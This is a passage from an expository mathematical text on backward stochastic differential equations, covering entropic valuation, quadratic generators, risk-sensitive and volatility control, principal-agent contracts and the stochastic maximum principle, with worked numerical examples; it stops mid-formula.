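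The word "entropic" comes from a second formula for the same value. *Backward SDEs with superquadratic growth* (Delbaen, Hu and Bao, 2009) studies valuations that equal the minimum, over alternative probabilities Q, of the expected payment under Q plus a penalty for departing from the original probabilities. Under Q, the noise W has a drift q, and in the entropic case the penalty accumulates at rate q²/(2λ). Its expected total is 1/λ times the relative entropy of Q, a standard measure of how different two probability models are. For ξ = W_T with λ = 2 and T = 1, a constant drift q gives q + q²/4, which has its minimum of −1 at q = −2. So a risk-averse agent who trusts her probabilities arrives at the same value as a risk-neutral agent who guards against a wrong model.

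The formula fails if e^{−λξ} has no finite mean. Take ξ = −W_T², a loss with mean −T and finite moments of every order. The expectation of e^{λW_T²} is 1/√(1 − 2λT) as long as λT < 1/2, so

Y_0 = (1/(2λ)) log(1 − 2λT).

With T = 1 this value is about −1.39 for λ = 0.25, −2.01 for λ = 0.4 and −3.99 for λ = 0.49. When λT ≥ 1/2 there is no finite value, and the equation has no solution. For any solution Y, e^{−λY} would be a positive local martingale, whose mean can fall over time but never rise. Its mean at time T is infinite, so its starting value would have to be infinite too. Someone who receives W_T² instead of paying it has the value (1/(2λ)) log(1 + 2λT), which is finite for every λ and T.

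### Controlling a system when risk matters

A risk-sensitive controller minimizes (1/λ) log E[e^{λC}], where C is the total cost, instead of the expected cost. When λ is small, this is roughly the mean of C plus λ/2 times its variance. Since Y is now a cost, the risk penalty has a plus sign.

Consider a state that follows dX = α dt + dW, where the controller pays α² per unit of time for the push α and X_T² at the end. Changing the state by one unit changes the expected future cost, adjusted for risk, by Z. The push α therefore adds α² + αZ per unit of time, and the best choice, α = −Z/2, adds −Z²/4. Together with the charge for risk, the generator is

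f = (λ/2 − 1/4)|Z|².

The same change of variable solves this equation, with λ − 1/2 in place of λ and the signs for a cost. If the state is x and the remaining time is s, the best push is

α = −x / (1 + (1 − 2λ)s).

With one unit of time left, the controller pushes back at rate x/2 if λ = 0, x if λ = 1/2 and 2x if λ = 3/4. At λ = 1 every plan has infinite cost, which Peter Whittle, who developed much of the theory, called "neurotic breakdown". Without control, the breakdown would already occur at λ = 1/2. With control, the penalty for risk at λ = 1/2 exactly cancels the benefit of control, and the value is x² + s, the mean of X_T² without control.

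### Existence and uniqueness for other quadratic generators

Most quadratic BSDEs have no explicit solution. In *Backward stochastic differential equations and partial differential equations with quadratic growth*, Kobylanski (2000) proved existence, comparison and stability results for real-valued Y when ξ is bounded and f is continuous and grows at most quadratically in Z. Bouchard's version of the existence proof takes an exponential of Y, which gives a new generator whose upper bound has no quadratic term. It then truncates this generator where |Z| is large, so that earlier theorems provide a solution, and raises the truncation level. By the comparison theorem, the successive solutions are monotone, so they converge.

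Boundedness of ξ excludes even W_T. In 2006 Briand and Hu, in *BSDE with quadratic growth and unbounded terminal value*, replaced it with a condition on exponential moments. If

|f(t, y, z)| ≤ a + b|y| + (c/2)|z|² and E[exp(c e^{bT}|ξ|)] is finite,

the equation has at least one solution. For f = −(λ/2)|Z|² the condition says that e^{λ|ξ|} has a finite mean. For ξ = −W_T² this holds exactly when λT < 1/2, so in that example the theorem is as strong as it could be. To prove it for a nonnegative ξ, Briand and Hu cap the payment at n and solve the capped equation with Kobylanski's theorem. The solutions rise with n but stay below a bound that does not depend on n. That bound is random and may be very large, so they stop the clock when it first reaches a level k, let n grow, and only then let k grow.

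An equation with a quadratic generator can have more than one solution. The previous section described a gambler whose wealth X starts at 1, never falls below 0 and is certain to end at 0. The process Y = −(1/λ) log(1 + X) solves the equation with f = −(λ/2)|Z|² and ξ = 0, because 1 + X is driven by fair bets. It starts at −(log 2)/λ, although the natural value of receiving nothing is 0. X can become arbitrarily large before the gambler loses everything, so this solution is unbounded and does not contradict uniqueness among bounded solutions. Tevzadze's *Solvability of Backward Stochastic Differential Equations with Quadratic Growth* (2007) proved existence and uniqueness by a contraction argument that resembles the Lipschitz proof but measures Z by the largest forecast, at any date, of the integral of Z² still to come.

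For unbounded ξ, Briand and Hu, in *Quadratic BSDEs with convex generators and unbounded terminal conditions*, proved comparison and uniqueness in 2008. They require f to be convex or concave in Z and Lipschitz in Y, and |ξ| to have exponential moments of all orders. Subtracting one solution from another is no help here, because the difference of two quadratic terms can be large even when the exposures are close. They instead study Y − θY′ for a number θ just below 1. Convexity gives

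f(z) ≤ θ f(z′) + (1 − θ) f((z − θz′)/(1 − θ)),

so what remains after subtracting θf(z′) is quadratic in the single quantity z − θz′, and an exponential change of variable removes it. The result is that Y − θY′ is at most 1 − θ times a finite quantity, and letting θ tend to 1 gives Y ≤ Y′. Later work needs only certain exponential moments.

The strict part of their comparison theorem is weaker than in the Lipschitz case. If Y ≤ Y′ and the two values agree at the start, the theorem guarantees only that the payments coincide with positive probability, whereas in the Lipschitz case they coincide with probability one.

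### Charges that grow faster than the square

Delbaen and colleagues study generators f = −g(Z), where g is convex, nonnegative and zero at zero. They prove that three conditions are equivalent: g grows at most quadratically, the equation has exactly one bounded solution for every bounded ξ, and the corresponding valuation is strictly monotone, meaning that raising a payment in some outcomes and lowering it in none always raises its value.

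With a charge of g(Z) = Z⁴, brief bursts of large exposure can incur a fixed average charge while adding almost no variance. An exposure of 10 for one ten-thousandth of the time incurs an average charge of 1 per unit of time but adds variance at a rate of only 0.01. An exposure of 100 for a hundred-millionth of the time incurs the same average charge and adds a hundredth as much variance. This problem does not arise with a quadratic charge, which is always λ/2 times the variance.

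Delbaen and colleagues use bursts of this kind to construct a random payment ν that is always positive, equals T with probability at least 2/3, and has value 0 at the start. Its value at date t is the smaller of t and ν. This path rises without noise, so it cannot solve the BSDE, where a value with Z = 0 stays constant. For some other bounded payments, the equation has no bounded solution. Whenever a bounded solution exists, there are infinitely many, and they can start from any number below that solution's starting value.

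The difficulty is milder when ξ = Φ(X_T) for a bounded continuous function Φ and a state X with constant volatility. Delbaen and colleagues prove that a solution then exists with |Z_t| at most a constant times 1/√(T − t), so Z is bounded on every interval [0, t] with t < T. *Markovian quadratic and superquadratic BSDEs with an unbounded terminal condition* (2011) extends the analysis to unbounded Φ and nonconvex generators.

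### Systems with quadratic interaction

Kobylanski's method depends on the comparison theorem, which fails for systems. In 2011 Christoph Frei and Gonçalo dos Reis, studying investors who care about their gains relative to one another, showed that some quadratic systems have no solution even when ξ is bounded.

An example of this kind uses Ann and Ben from the previous section. Ben bets on W with stakes 1/√(T − t) until he has won or lost a, and then stops. His final payment is a or −a with equal probability, his value V has generator 0, and R is its sensitivity to the noise. Ann receives nothing at the end, and her value U has generator R² + ½S², where S is its sensitivity to the noise. By Itô's formula, the exponential of U_t + ∫_0^t R² ds has no drift. Since it is also positive, e^{U_0} cannot be smaller than the mean of exp(∫_0^T R² ds). The integral of R² has the same distribution as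 the time a Brownian motion takes to leave the interval from −a to a. Its exponential has mean 1/cos(a√2) if a is below π/(2√2), about 1.11, and infinite mean otherwise. For a = 1, Ann's value at the start is about 1.86. For a = 1.2 there is no solution, even though Ben's final payment is still only 1.2 or −1.2 with equal probability.

Theorems that recover existence restrict the size of the payments or the way the components interact. Tevzadze's contraction argument also works for systems if ξ is small enough. Fan, Hu and Tang treat systems in which each generator is quadratic in its own component's sensitivity and grows more slowly in the others. Ann's generator violates this condition because of its R² term. *Multi-Dimensional Super-Linear Backward Stochastic Volterra Integral Equations* (2022) restates their existence and uniqueness theorem for bounded ξ and a version for unbounded ξ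 in which each generator depends only on its own component's sensitivity. In 2018, Hao Xing and Gordan Žitković proved existence and uniqueness for a wide class of quadratic systems in which the data depend only on the current state. Their applications include market equilibrium and games.

### Risk aversion relative to wealth

Under exponential utility, a gamble of plus or minus 50 costs a rich person as much as a poor one. Replacing λ by γ/Y makes the charge fall as the value rises:

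f = −(γ/2)|Z|²/Y, for Y > 0.

A power of Y now does what the exponential did before. For γ other than 1, Itô's formula shows that Y^{1−γ} has no dt term, so

Y_t = (E[ξ^{1−γ} | F_t])^{1/(1−γ)}.

This is the certainty equivalent of an agent with constant relative risk aversion γ. For an agent with γ = 2, a payment of 50 or 150 with equal probability is worth 75, and one of 500 or 1,500 is worth 750. Epstein–Zin recursive utility contains the same variance term, plus a term for current consumption, and the power change of variable also removes the variance term there.

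Dividing by Y makes the equation harder than the exponential case, because the |Z|²/Y term can grow without bound as Y approaches zero. Bahlali and Tangpi study this problem in *BSDEs driven by |z|^2/y and applications* (2019), for positive payments ξ and generators f that lie between 0 and an expression with leading term δ|z|²/y, where δ ≥ 0. They prove that a solution exists between the solutions of two simpler equations. For uniqueness, they also assume that ξ is bounded and f is jointly convex in Y and Z. One application is continuous-time Kreps–Porteus utility, in which the agent may care about when uncertainty resolves.

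For f = δ|z|²/y with δ ≥ 0, the certainty equivalent uses the power 2δ + 1, which is at least 1. With δ = 1, the payment of 50 or 150 is worth about 120.5, more than its mean of 100. Someone who values a gain at more than its mean likes risk, while someone who values a cost at more than its mean is cautious. Aversion to risky gains requires δ < 0, which their condition f ≥ 0 excludes. For γ above 1, the power 1 − γ is negative, so a payment with any positive probability of being zero is worth nothing.

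## How a BSDE gives the value of a control problem

The previous section found the best push for a risk-sensitive controller by optimising inside the generator. The comparison theorem justifies this step, most simply when the possible actions are bounded. Take a controller who influences only the drift of a random state,

dX = a dt + dW, with |a| ≤ 1 and X_0 = 0.

At each time t, she chooses the rate a_t at which she pushes, using only what she has seen of X so far. She wants to maximize the expected value of g(X_T) − ∫_0^T ½a_t² dt, where g(X_T) is her reward at the end and ½a_t² is the penalty per unit of time for pushing at rate a_t.

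### An action that changes the probabilities

One way to model the effect of the control a is to fix the noise W and let a change the path. The weak formulation instead fixes the set of possible paths and lets a change their probabilities.

Suppose X moves up or down by √h every h units of time. Without a push, each direction has probability 1/2. A push a raises the probability of an upward step to (1 + a√h)/2, so the average step becomes ah, while its variance stays close to h. With h = 0.01 and a = 1, upward steps have probability 0.55, and a hundred steps raise X by 1 on average. Compared with no push, the probability of a whole path changes by a factor 1 + a√h for each upward step and 1 − a√h for each downward one. The logarithm of such a factor is about ±a√h − a²h/2, so as h shrinks to 0 the product tends to

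L_T = exp(∫_0^T a dX − ½∫_0^T a² dt).

Girsanov's theorem makes this exact in continuous time. Let X be a Brownian motion under a reference probability P_0, and let P_a be P_0 reweighted by L_T. If a is bounded and depends only on the past of X, then W^a = X − ∫ a dt is a Brownian motion under P_a, so dX = a dt + dW^a, as the problem requires. Because L_T is always positive, the same events have probability zero under every policy.

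Dynamic programming also leads to the weak formulation, because once the controller knows X_t, she faces a problem with different probabilities from the original. Pham remarked in 2005 that the literature did not clearly establish that the strong and weak formulations have the same value.

### One linear equation for each policy

Fix a policy a, and let Y^a_t be the expected reward still to come under P_a, net of future costs. Subtracting the costs already paid from Y^a_t gives a forecast of the final total, which is a martingale under P_a. By the martingale representation theorem,

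dY^a = ½a² dt + Z^a dW^a.

Replacing dW^a by dX − a dt gives

−dY^a = (aZ^a − ½a²) dt − Z^a dX, with Y^a_T = g(X_T).

Under P_0, X is a Brownian motion, so this is a linear BSDE driven by X instead of W. The noise and the terminal condition are the same for every policy, and only the generator differs. Z^a is the change in value per unit change in X, so a drift of a adds value at rate aZ^a and subtracts it at rate ½a².

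Now let f(z) be the largest value of az − a²/2 over |a| ≤ 1. The best a is z itself when |z| ≤ 1, and otherwise 1 or −1 with the sign of z, so

f(z) = z²/2 for |z| ≤ 1, and f(z) = |z| − 1/2 for |z| > 1.

The slope of f is at most 1 in absolute value, so the BSDE with generator f and terminal condition g(X_T) has exactly one square-integrable solution (Y, Z) if g(X_T) has finite variance. Since f is at least as large as the generator of any policy, the comparison theorem gives Y_t ≥ Y^a_t for every policy a and date t. The policy a* that equals Z_t truncated to [−1, 1] has a generator that agrees with f along the solution. So (Y, Z) also solves the linear equation for a*, and uniqueness gives Y = Y^{a*}. Therefore Y_0 is the largest attainable value, and a* attains it.

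El Karoui and colleagues prove this for a general class of problems in which the controller can also influence the discount rate. They use the strict part of the comparison theorem to show that a policy is optimal if and only if, at almost every date, it attains the best value inside the generator, evaluated at the solution (Y, Z). Such a policy also remains optimal from every later date. If no action attains the best value, a policy that comes within ε of it at every date, and within ε of the best final reward, loses at most ε(T + 1)e^{CT}, where C is the Lipschitz constant.

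With g(x) = 2x, the solution is Y_t = 2X_t + 1.5(T − t) and Z = 2, because f(2) = 1.5. The best action is 1 throughout, and the value at the start is 1.5T. Direct calculation gives the same value, since pushing at rate 1 raises X_T by T on average, which is worth 2T, and incurs a running cost of T/2. Pushing at rate 1/2 would give only 0.875T. If the controller could choose any a, she would push at rate 2 and get 2T, but the generator would then be z²/2 everywhere, which requires the theorems for quadratic generators instead of Pardoux and Peng's.

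The optimal action can also depend on the state. Suppose g(x) = |x| and T = 1, so the controller wants X to end far from 0 on either side. Z always lies between −1 and 1, so the exponential change of variable from the previous section applies and gives Y_t = log E[e^{|X_T|} | F_t], with the expectation under P_0. The value at time 0 is 1.02, compared with 0.80 for a controller who never pushes. No constant push improves on 0.80, and pushing at rate 1 throughout gives 0.67. The optimal controller does not push when X is 0 and otherwise pushes it away from 0. If X is 1 at t = 1/2, she pushes at rate 0.94.

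### Concave generators as minimisation problems

The argument also works in reverse. A concave function is the lowest of the straight lines and planes that lie on or above it, so a concave generator can be written as

f(y, z) = min over (β, γ) of [F(β, γ) + βy + γz],

where F(β, γ) is the largest value of f(y, z) − βy − γz over all y and z. For each pair (β, γ) the expression in brackets is a linear generator, and if f is Lipschitz with constant C, only pairs between −C and C matter. El Karoui and colleagues show that the solution of the BSDE is the smallest of the corresponding linear solutions:

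Y_t = min over (β, γ) of E[ Γ_T ξ + ∫_t^T Γ_s F(β_s, γ_s) ds | F_t ],

where Γ is the discount factor of the linear equation with coefficients β and γ. So any BSDE with a concave Lipschitz generator gives the value of a problem in which an imaginary opponent chooses a discount rate −β and a drift γ for the noise, and pays F for the choice.

For f = −κ|z|, F is 0 if |γ| ≤ κ and infinite otherwise. The value is therefore the lowest expected payment over all models in which the noise has a drift between −κ and κ. This explains why, in the game with two coin tosses, a charge of 0.1|Z| reduced the value after a first head from 2 to 1.8. Someone who thinks the second coin's probability of heads may be as low as 0.45 would also value a payment of 4 on heads at 0.45 × 4 = 1.8.

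When f is the generator of a recursive utility, the minimum is over ordinary utilities with different discount rates and risk premiums. For a convex generator, the minimum becomes a maximum. The trader who borrows at a rate R and lends at a lower rate r has such a generator. El Karoui and colleagues show that the price of her contract is the highest price it would have in hypothetical markets with a single interest rate, which may move over time between r and R. The market that gives this price has rate R when she is borrowing and r when she is not.

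### The partial differential equation

When the reward depends only on the final state, so that the value is a function u(t, X_t), Itô's formula turns the BSDE into a partial differential equation if u is smooth. For the controller with |a| ≤ 1 it is

∂u/∂t + ½ ∂²u/∂x² + max over |a| ≤ 1 of [a ∂u/∂x − ½a²] = 0, with u(T, x) = g(x).

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Pham derives it directly from Bellman's principle by letting the controller hold an action fixed for a short period h, applying Itô's formula to the value at the end of the period, and letting h tend to 0. The maximised quantity is the Hamiltonian. The same correspondence holds for any state that follows dX = b dt + σ dW and any suitable generator f. If

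∂u/∂t + b ∂u/∂x + ½σ² ∂²u/∂x² + f(t, x, u, σ ∂u/∂x) = 0

has a smooth solution that satisfies u(T, x) = g(x) and does not grow too fast, then Y_t = u(t, X_t) and Z_t = σ ∂u/∂x solve the BSDE. This is the nonlinear Feynman–Kac formula. The classical formula of Richard Feynman and Mark Kac covers the case in which f is linear in u, where u is an expectation of discounted rewards.

The function u need not be smooth. If b, σ and f are all zero, for example, u(t, x) = g(x) at every date, so u has any kinks that g has. El Karoui and colleagues therefore define u from the BSDE. They start the state at x at time t and let u(t, x) be the value of Y at t, which is not random because it depends only on noise after t. When Y is one-dimensional, they use the comparison theorem to prove that u is a viscosity solution. This means that the left-hand side of the equation, computed for a smooth function that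 touches u instead of for u itself, must be at least 0 where the function touches u from above and at most 0 where it touches u from below. Under a further condition on how f varies with x, u is the only viscosity solution.

Unlike the partial differential equation, the BSDE gives the optimal action through Z even when u has no derivative, and it allows the reward to depend on the whole path. Suppose the controller receives twice the average of X between 0 and T. A later push has less time to raise the average, so Z_t = 2(1 − t/T). She pushes at rate 1 until T/2, then reduces the push steadily to 0 at T, and the value at the start is 7T/12. Here, adding the running total of X as a second state variable would recover a partial differential equation. Other rewards may require many past values of X, or the whole path, as state variables, but the BSDE is still an equation for one Y and one Z.

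### When the objective is itself a BSDE solution

So far the controller has maximised an expectation. She might instead maximise a value Y_0 that comes from a BSDE whose generator f(X, Y, Z, a) depends on Y and Z even before any optimisation, as it does for a person with recursive utility. In 1992 Peng extended dynamic programming to such objectives. Let G^a_{t,s}[η] be the value at t of receiving η at s under policy a, that is, the solution at t of the BSDE with terminal condition η at date s. Then the largest attainable value u satisfies

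u(t, X_t) = max over a of G^a_{t,s}[u(s, X_s)].

The proof starts with the flow property, by which the value of any policy at t equals G^a_{t,s} applied to its value at s. That value at s is at most u(s, X_s), and by the comparison theorem, replacing it with u(s, X_s) can't lower the value at t. So no policy does better than the right-hand side. Conversely, the controller can follow any policy until s and then switch to one that almost attains u(s, X_s), and the a priori estimates bound the resulting loss. Without comparison, a better continuation could make the whole plan worse, and the principle would fail.

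For example, an investor may hold any amount a between 0 and 1 in a share with average growth rate μ and volatility σ. Cash earns no interest, and she evaluates her final wealth with the generator −κ|Z|. For a constant a, her value is her current wealth plus (μ − κσ)a per unit of remaining time. Her best choice is a = 1 if μ/σ exceeds κ and a = 0 if μ/σ is below κ. With μ = 0.06 and σ = 0.2, an investor with κ = 0.1 holds 1, which adds 0.04 to her value per remaining year, while one with κ = 0.4 holds nothing. By the duality above, the investor behaves as if the share grew at the rate μ − κσ.

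The method extends to games in which one player wants a large Y_0 and the other a small one. The outcome may depend on which player can respond to the other's moves, so there is a lower value and an upper value. The two are equal under the Isaacs condition, which requires that maximising the generator over one player's action and then minimising over the other's gives the same result as the opposite order. It holds when each player's action adds its own term to the drift and has its own cost. Luo, Wei and Wen (2026), in *Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Recursive Differential Games with Jumps*, prove a dynamic programming principle for such games over an infinite horizon. To control the distant future, they require the sensitivity of the coefficients to fade fast enough for its total over all time to be finite, instead of assuming, as earlier work did, that the generator falls as Y rises.

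### Control of volatility

A change of probabilities can produce a drift only where there is noise. For example, if a saver spends from a bank balance that earns a fixed rate, the balance has no noise, so no reweighting of paths can represent her spending. For this reason, Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi (2015), in *Dynamic programming approach to Principal-Agent problems*, assume that the controlled drift is always the volatility times a bounded factor.

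The problem is more serious if the action changes the volatility itself. If we record a path of volatility 1 at ten thousand evenly spaced moments in one unit of time and add up the squared changes, the total is almost always between 0.95 and 1.05. For volatility 2 it is almost always between 3.8 and 4.2. With continuous observation the totals are exactly 1 and 4, so a path that is possible under one volatility is impossible under the other. No positive factor L_T can then convert one set of probabilities into the other, so Girsanov's theorem cannot handle this case.

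The partial differential equation shows the difficulty in another way. Let dX = a dW, where the controller chooses a between 1 and 2 and pays nothing for it. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is

∂u/∂t + max over a of [½a² ∂²u/∂x²] = 0.

The best volatility a depends on the second derivative of u, while the generator of a BSDE depends only on Y and Z, which correspond to u and its first derivative. If the reward is X_T², the controller chooses a = 2 and the value is X_t² + 4(T − t). If the reward is −X_T², the controller chooses a = 1 and the value is −X_t² − (T − t). At X_t = 0, the first derivative is 0 in both cases, but the best volatilities are different.

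Second-order BSDEs, which Mete Soner, Nizar Touzi and Jianfeng Zhang introduced, solve this problem with a third unknown, K. The equation is

Y_t = ξ + ∫_t^T F ds − ∫_t^T Z dX + K_T − K_t,

and it must hold under every volatility the controller could choose. F is the generator after optimising over the actions that produce a given volatility. K starts at 0 and never decreases. For ξ = X_T² in the example, F = 0, Z = 2X, and

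K_t = ∫_0^t (4 − a_s²) ds,

so K adds up the loss from choosing a volatility below 2. With T = 1, a controller who keeps a = 1 ends with K_T = 3, and her expected reward is 1 instead of 4. The solution requires the smallest possible expected K_T over all volatilities to be zero, since otherwise one could raise Y and K together and get another solution. Y is then the largest of the ordinary BSDE solutions, one for each way of choosing the volatility.

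Cvitanić and colleagues need a single definition of ∫ Z dX that is valid under all these probabilities. To get one, they assume the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute.

### Contracts for hidden effort

In a principal–agent problem, a principal owns an output X and hires an agent to work on it. The principal sees X but not the agent's effort a, so the payment ξ at time T can depend only on the path of X. The agent accepts if his expected pay minus the cost of effort is at least R. The weak formulation suits this problem well because the payment depends on a path both can see, and effort affects only the probabilities of the paths.

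Suppose the agent has the same choices and costs as the controller above, with |a| ≤ 1 and cost a²/2. His value from a contract ξ is the solution of the BSDE with generator f and terminal condition ξ. Running the same equation forward gives

ξ = Y_0 + ∫_0^T Z dX − ∫_0^T f(Z) dt.

Every contract with suitable moments has this form for exactly one Y_0 and Z. So the principal can choose Y_0 ≥ R and Z instead of searching over all functions of the path, knowing the agent will respond with Z truncated to [−1, 1]. Her problem becomes an ordinary control problem with two state variables, the output X and the agent's value Y. Cvitanić and colleagues credit the idea to Yuliy Sannikov, who used it for contracts without a final date.

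If the principal maximises the expected value of X_T − ξ, the optimal Z is 1 and the contract is ξ = R + X_T − T/2. The agent keeps the whole output in return for a fixed fee, pushes at rate 1, and ends with R on average. The principal receives T/2 − R for certain. If the agent has exponential utility with risk aversion η, bearing risk costs him ηZ²/2 per unit of time, and the optimal Z is 1/(1 + η). With η = 1, he receives half of any change in output and pushes at rate 1/2, and the principal's expected profit falls to T/4 − R. The optimal contract is linear in output, as Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom found in 1987 in the first continuous-time model of this kind.

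In general, the principal's own problem is hard even when the agent controls only the drift. Z multiplies the noise in Y, so the principal is choosing a volatility, and her Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is nonlinear in the second derivatives. *Backward SDE characterization of the finite horizon Principal-Agent problem* (Huang and Touzi, 2026) avoids that equation when the agent is risk-neutral and the discount rate doesn't depend on chance or on anyone's actions. It solves one ordinary BSDE whose terminal condition is the principal's income ℓ before she pays the agent. If the solution starts at P_0, the interest rate is zero and the principal has utility function g, her value is g^conc(P_0 − R), where g^conc is the smallest concave function that is at least g everywhere. For ℓ = X_T and g(x) = x this gives T/2 − R again.

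The concave function appears because the principal can build gambles into the contract. If she sets Z to a very large number for a very short time, the agent's promised value moves up or down almost at random, because his bounded effort has almost no time to affect it. Huang and Touzi give an example in which the output is worth nothing to the principal, and her utility is 0 for any loss, x for a gain x below 1, and 1 for a gain of 1 or more. With R = 0.5, she could offer a gamble in which the agent pays her 1 with probability 0.99 and receives 149 with probability 0.01. The agent receives 0.5 on average, and the principal's expected utility is 0.99. By making her loss rarer and larger, she can bring her expected utility as close as she likes to 1, which is her value, but no contract attains it.

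When the agent also controls the volatility, the principal needs a second instrument. She can measure the variance of the output along its path, so Cvitanić and colleagues let her reward or penalise it:

dY = Z dX + ½Γ d⟨X⟩ − H(Y, Z, Γ) dt,

where d⟨X⟩ is the variance that X accumulates in dt, and H is the largest net gain per unit of time that any of the agent's actions could give him. Under such a contract, the agent's value is Y_0 and his best responses are the actions that attain H. Suppose he can let the output fluctuate with volatility 2 at no cost, or pay 0.6 per unit of time to keep the volatility at 1. A penalty of 0.2 per unit of variance makes the two equally good for him, since he loses 0.8 per unit of time either way. Any larger penalty makes him choose the steady output.

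Cvitanić and colleagues use second-order BSDEs to prove that the principal loses nothing by offering only contracts of this form, as long as at least one of them is admissible. The agent's value from an arbitrary contract has a K that need not accumulate at a finite rate, so there may be no Γ that reproduces it exactly, but a contract of the special form comes as close as necessary. Chiusolo and Hubert (2024), in *A new approach to principal-agent problems with volatility control*, reach the same contracts with ordinary BSDEs. They first let the principal choose the variance, so the agent can choose only among actions that produce it. They then show that the principal can do equally well by offering a contract with the right Γ.

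All of this assumes that the agent's objective stays the same over time. If it changes, the principal has to track a separate value for each date from which the agent might judge the future. Her problem then becomes one of controlling an extended Volterra system, a term used by Possamaï and Talbi (2025) in *Optimal control of Volterra integral diffusions and application to contract theory*.

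## Shadow prices and the stochastic maximum principle

Dynamic programming finds the value of every position and derives the best action from those values. The maximum principle instead starts from a single plan and tests whether a small change to it would lower the cost. Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed it in the 1950s for systems without noise, and extending it to systems with noise requires a BSDE.

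The state follows dX = b(X, u) dt + σ(X, u) dW, and the controller chooses the action u to minimize

J(u) = E[ ∫_0^T c(X, u) dt + g(X_T) ].

Here c is a running cost and g a final cost. For rewards instead of costs, every "minimize" below becomes "maximize".

### The effect of a small change

Suppose the controller replaces an optimal u by u + εv, where v is another adapted process and ε is a small number. The state then changes by about εX¹, where X¹ starts at 0 and follows

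dX¹ = (b_x X¹ + b_u v) dt + (σ_x X¹ + σ_u v) dW.

The subscripts denote derivatives, taken along the original path. Per unit of ε, the cost changes by

E[ g_x(X_T) X¹_T + ∫_0^T (c_x X¹ + c_u v) dt ].

To use this formula directly, one would have to solve for X¹ again for every v. The adjoint equation removes the need. It is the linear BSDE

−dp = (b_x p + σ_x q + c_x) dt − q dW,  with p_T = g_x(X_T),

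in which p takes the place of Y and q that of Z. When the product rule is applied to pX¹, the terms in b_x and σ_x cancel, and the dt part that remains is b_u p v + σ_u q v − c_x X¹. Since X¹ starts at 0, the expectation of p_T X¹_T is the expected integral of this expression. Substituting it into the change in cost cancels c_x X¹ as well and leaves

E ∫_0^T (b_u p + σ_u q + c_u) v dt.

The bracket is the derivative in u of the Hamiltonian

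H(x, u, p, q) = b(x, u) p + σ(x, u) q + c(x, u).

If u may be any number, the derivative H_u must be zero at almost every date, because otherwise the controller could lower the cost by choosing v with the opposite sign to H_u. If the permitted actions form a convex set, meaning that any average of two permitted actions is also permitted, then H_u·(a − u) must be at least 0 for every permitted a. *Stochastic maximum principle for optimal control problem with varying terminal time* (2024) credits this way of varying the control to Bensoussan and Bismut.

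### What p and q measure

The formula for linear BSDEs gives

p_t = E[ Γ_T g_x(X_T) + ∫_t^T Γ_s c_x ds | F_t ],  where dΓ = Γ(b_x ds + σ_x dW) and Γ_t = 1.

Γ_s is also the amount by which the state at s changes if the state at t increases by one unit and the actions stay the same. So p_t, which economists call a shadow price, is the expected increase in all later costs from one more unit of the state now. If a debt grows at 3 per cent a year and the cost is the amount owed when it falls due in ten years, the shadow price of one euro of debt today is e^{0.3}, about 1.35.

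The process q measures how the shadow price responds to the noise. It enters the Hamiltonian through σq, because a more volatile state raises the expected cost if the shadow price rises when the state does.

*Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle* (Domingo-Enrich and Han, 2026) relates both processes to the least attainable cost V(t, x). If V is smooth, then p = ∂V/∂x and q = σ ∂²V/∂x² along the optimal path. The formula for q follows from applying to p the earlier rule that Z is the slope of Y in the state times the volatility.

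The process q also makes the test hard to use in computation. Without noise, one can guess a control, solve for the state forward and for p backward, choose the action that minimizes the Hamiltonian, and repeat. With noise, the backward step also involves the unknown q. Adjoint matching, a method for fine-tuning image generators, avoids q by solving a simpler backward equation separately along each simulated path. The solution ã is not adapted, because it depends on the path's future. But a least-squares fit of the control to −σã averages over the possible futures, and when the volatility depends only on time, this average is −σp. Domingo-Enrich and Han show that this training amounts to a continuous-time version of the iteration described above. In their experiments with state-dependent volatility, restoring the terms that the simpler equation drops measurably improved the control.

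### A worked example

Let dX = u dt + σ dW with constant σ, and let the cost be E[½∫_0^T u² dt + ½G X_T²] for some G > 0. The controller pays for pushing and for ending away from 0. The Hamiltonian is up + σq + ½u², which is smallest at u = −p. Neither the drift, the volatility nor the running cost depends on X, so the adjoint equation is

dp = q dW,  with p_T = G X_T.

The shadow price is therefore a martingale, and the controller expects to push equally hard at every later date. To solve the equation, try p = P(t)X. Then

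dp = (P′ − P²) X dt + σP dW.

The dt term must vanish, so P′ = P² with P(T) = G. This is a Riccati equation, the usual name for equations of this quadratic type, and its solution is

P(t) = G/(1 + G(T − t)),  with q = σP(t).

P is largest at the end, when no time is left to correct the state. With G = 1, T = 1, σ = 0.5 and X_0 = 2, the shadow price at the start is 1 and the controller pushes at rate −1. The least cost is

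V(t, x) = ½P(t)x² + ½σ² ln(1 + G(T − t)),

which is 1.087 at the start. Moving the initial state from 2 to 2.01 raises it by 0.010, as a shadow price of 1 implies. A controller who keeps pushing at rate −1 whatever happens pays 1.125, and one who does nothing pays 2.125.

### When the condition is sufficient

The condition can hold for a bad plan. In a problem without noise, let dX = u dt with |u| ≤ 1 and X_0 = 0, and let the cost be −½X_T², so the controller wants to end far from 0. If she keeps u = 0, then X and p stay at 0 and the Hamiltonian is 0 for every action, so the condition holds even though this plan has the highest possible cost.

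Pham gives a theorem that excludes such cases. In terms of costs, a plan is optimal if g is convex, H is convex jointly in the state and the action at the plan's own p and q, and the action minimizes H at every date. For any other plan (X′, u′), convexity bounds g(X′_T) − g(X_T) below by p_T(X′_T − X_T). The product rule then gives

J(u′) − J(u) ≥ E ∫_0^T [ H(X′, u′) − H(X, u) − H_x(X, u)(X′ − X) ] dt,

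with p and q held fixed. By convexity the bracket is at least H_u·(u′ − u), which is not negative when u minimizes H. The worked example satisfies all the conditions, so u = −P(t)X is optimal.

### Actions that change the volatility

When the controller has only a few options, such as running a machine or switching it off, she cannot change her action slightly. She can instead use a spike variation, taking a different action a for a short time ρ and then returning to the original plan.

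If the action affects only the drift, the spike moves the state by an amount of order ρ, and its effect on the cost is close to ρ(H(a) − H(u)). So u must minimize H over all permitted actions, even if they don't form a convex set. If the action affects the volatility, the spike moves the state by about (σ(a) − σ(u)) times the change in W, which is of order √ρ. The square of this movement is of order ρ, the same order as the effect being measured, so second derivatives matter too, as Hu, Liu and Tang (2026) recall in *Vector- and operator-valued backward stochastic equations with finite-variation drivers*.

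In 1990 Peng took account of them with a second adjoint equation. With one state it reads

−dS = [(2b_x + σ_x²)S + 2σ_x N + H_xx] dt − N dW,  with S_T = g_xx(X_T),

and the optimal u must satisfy, for every permitted a,

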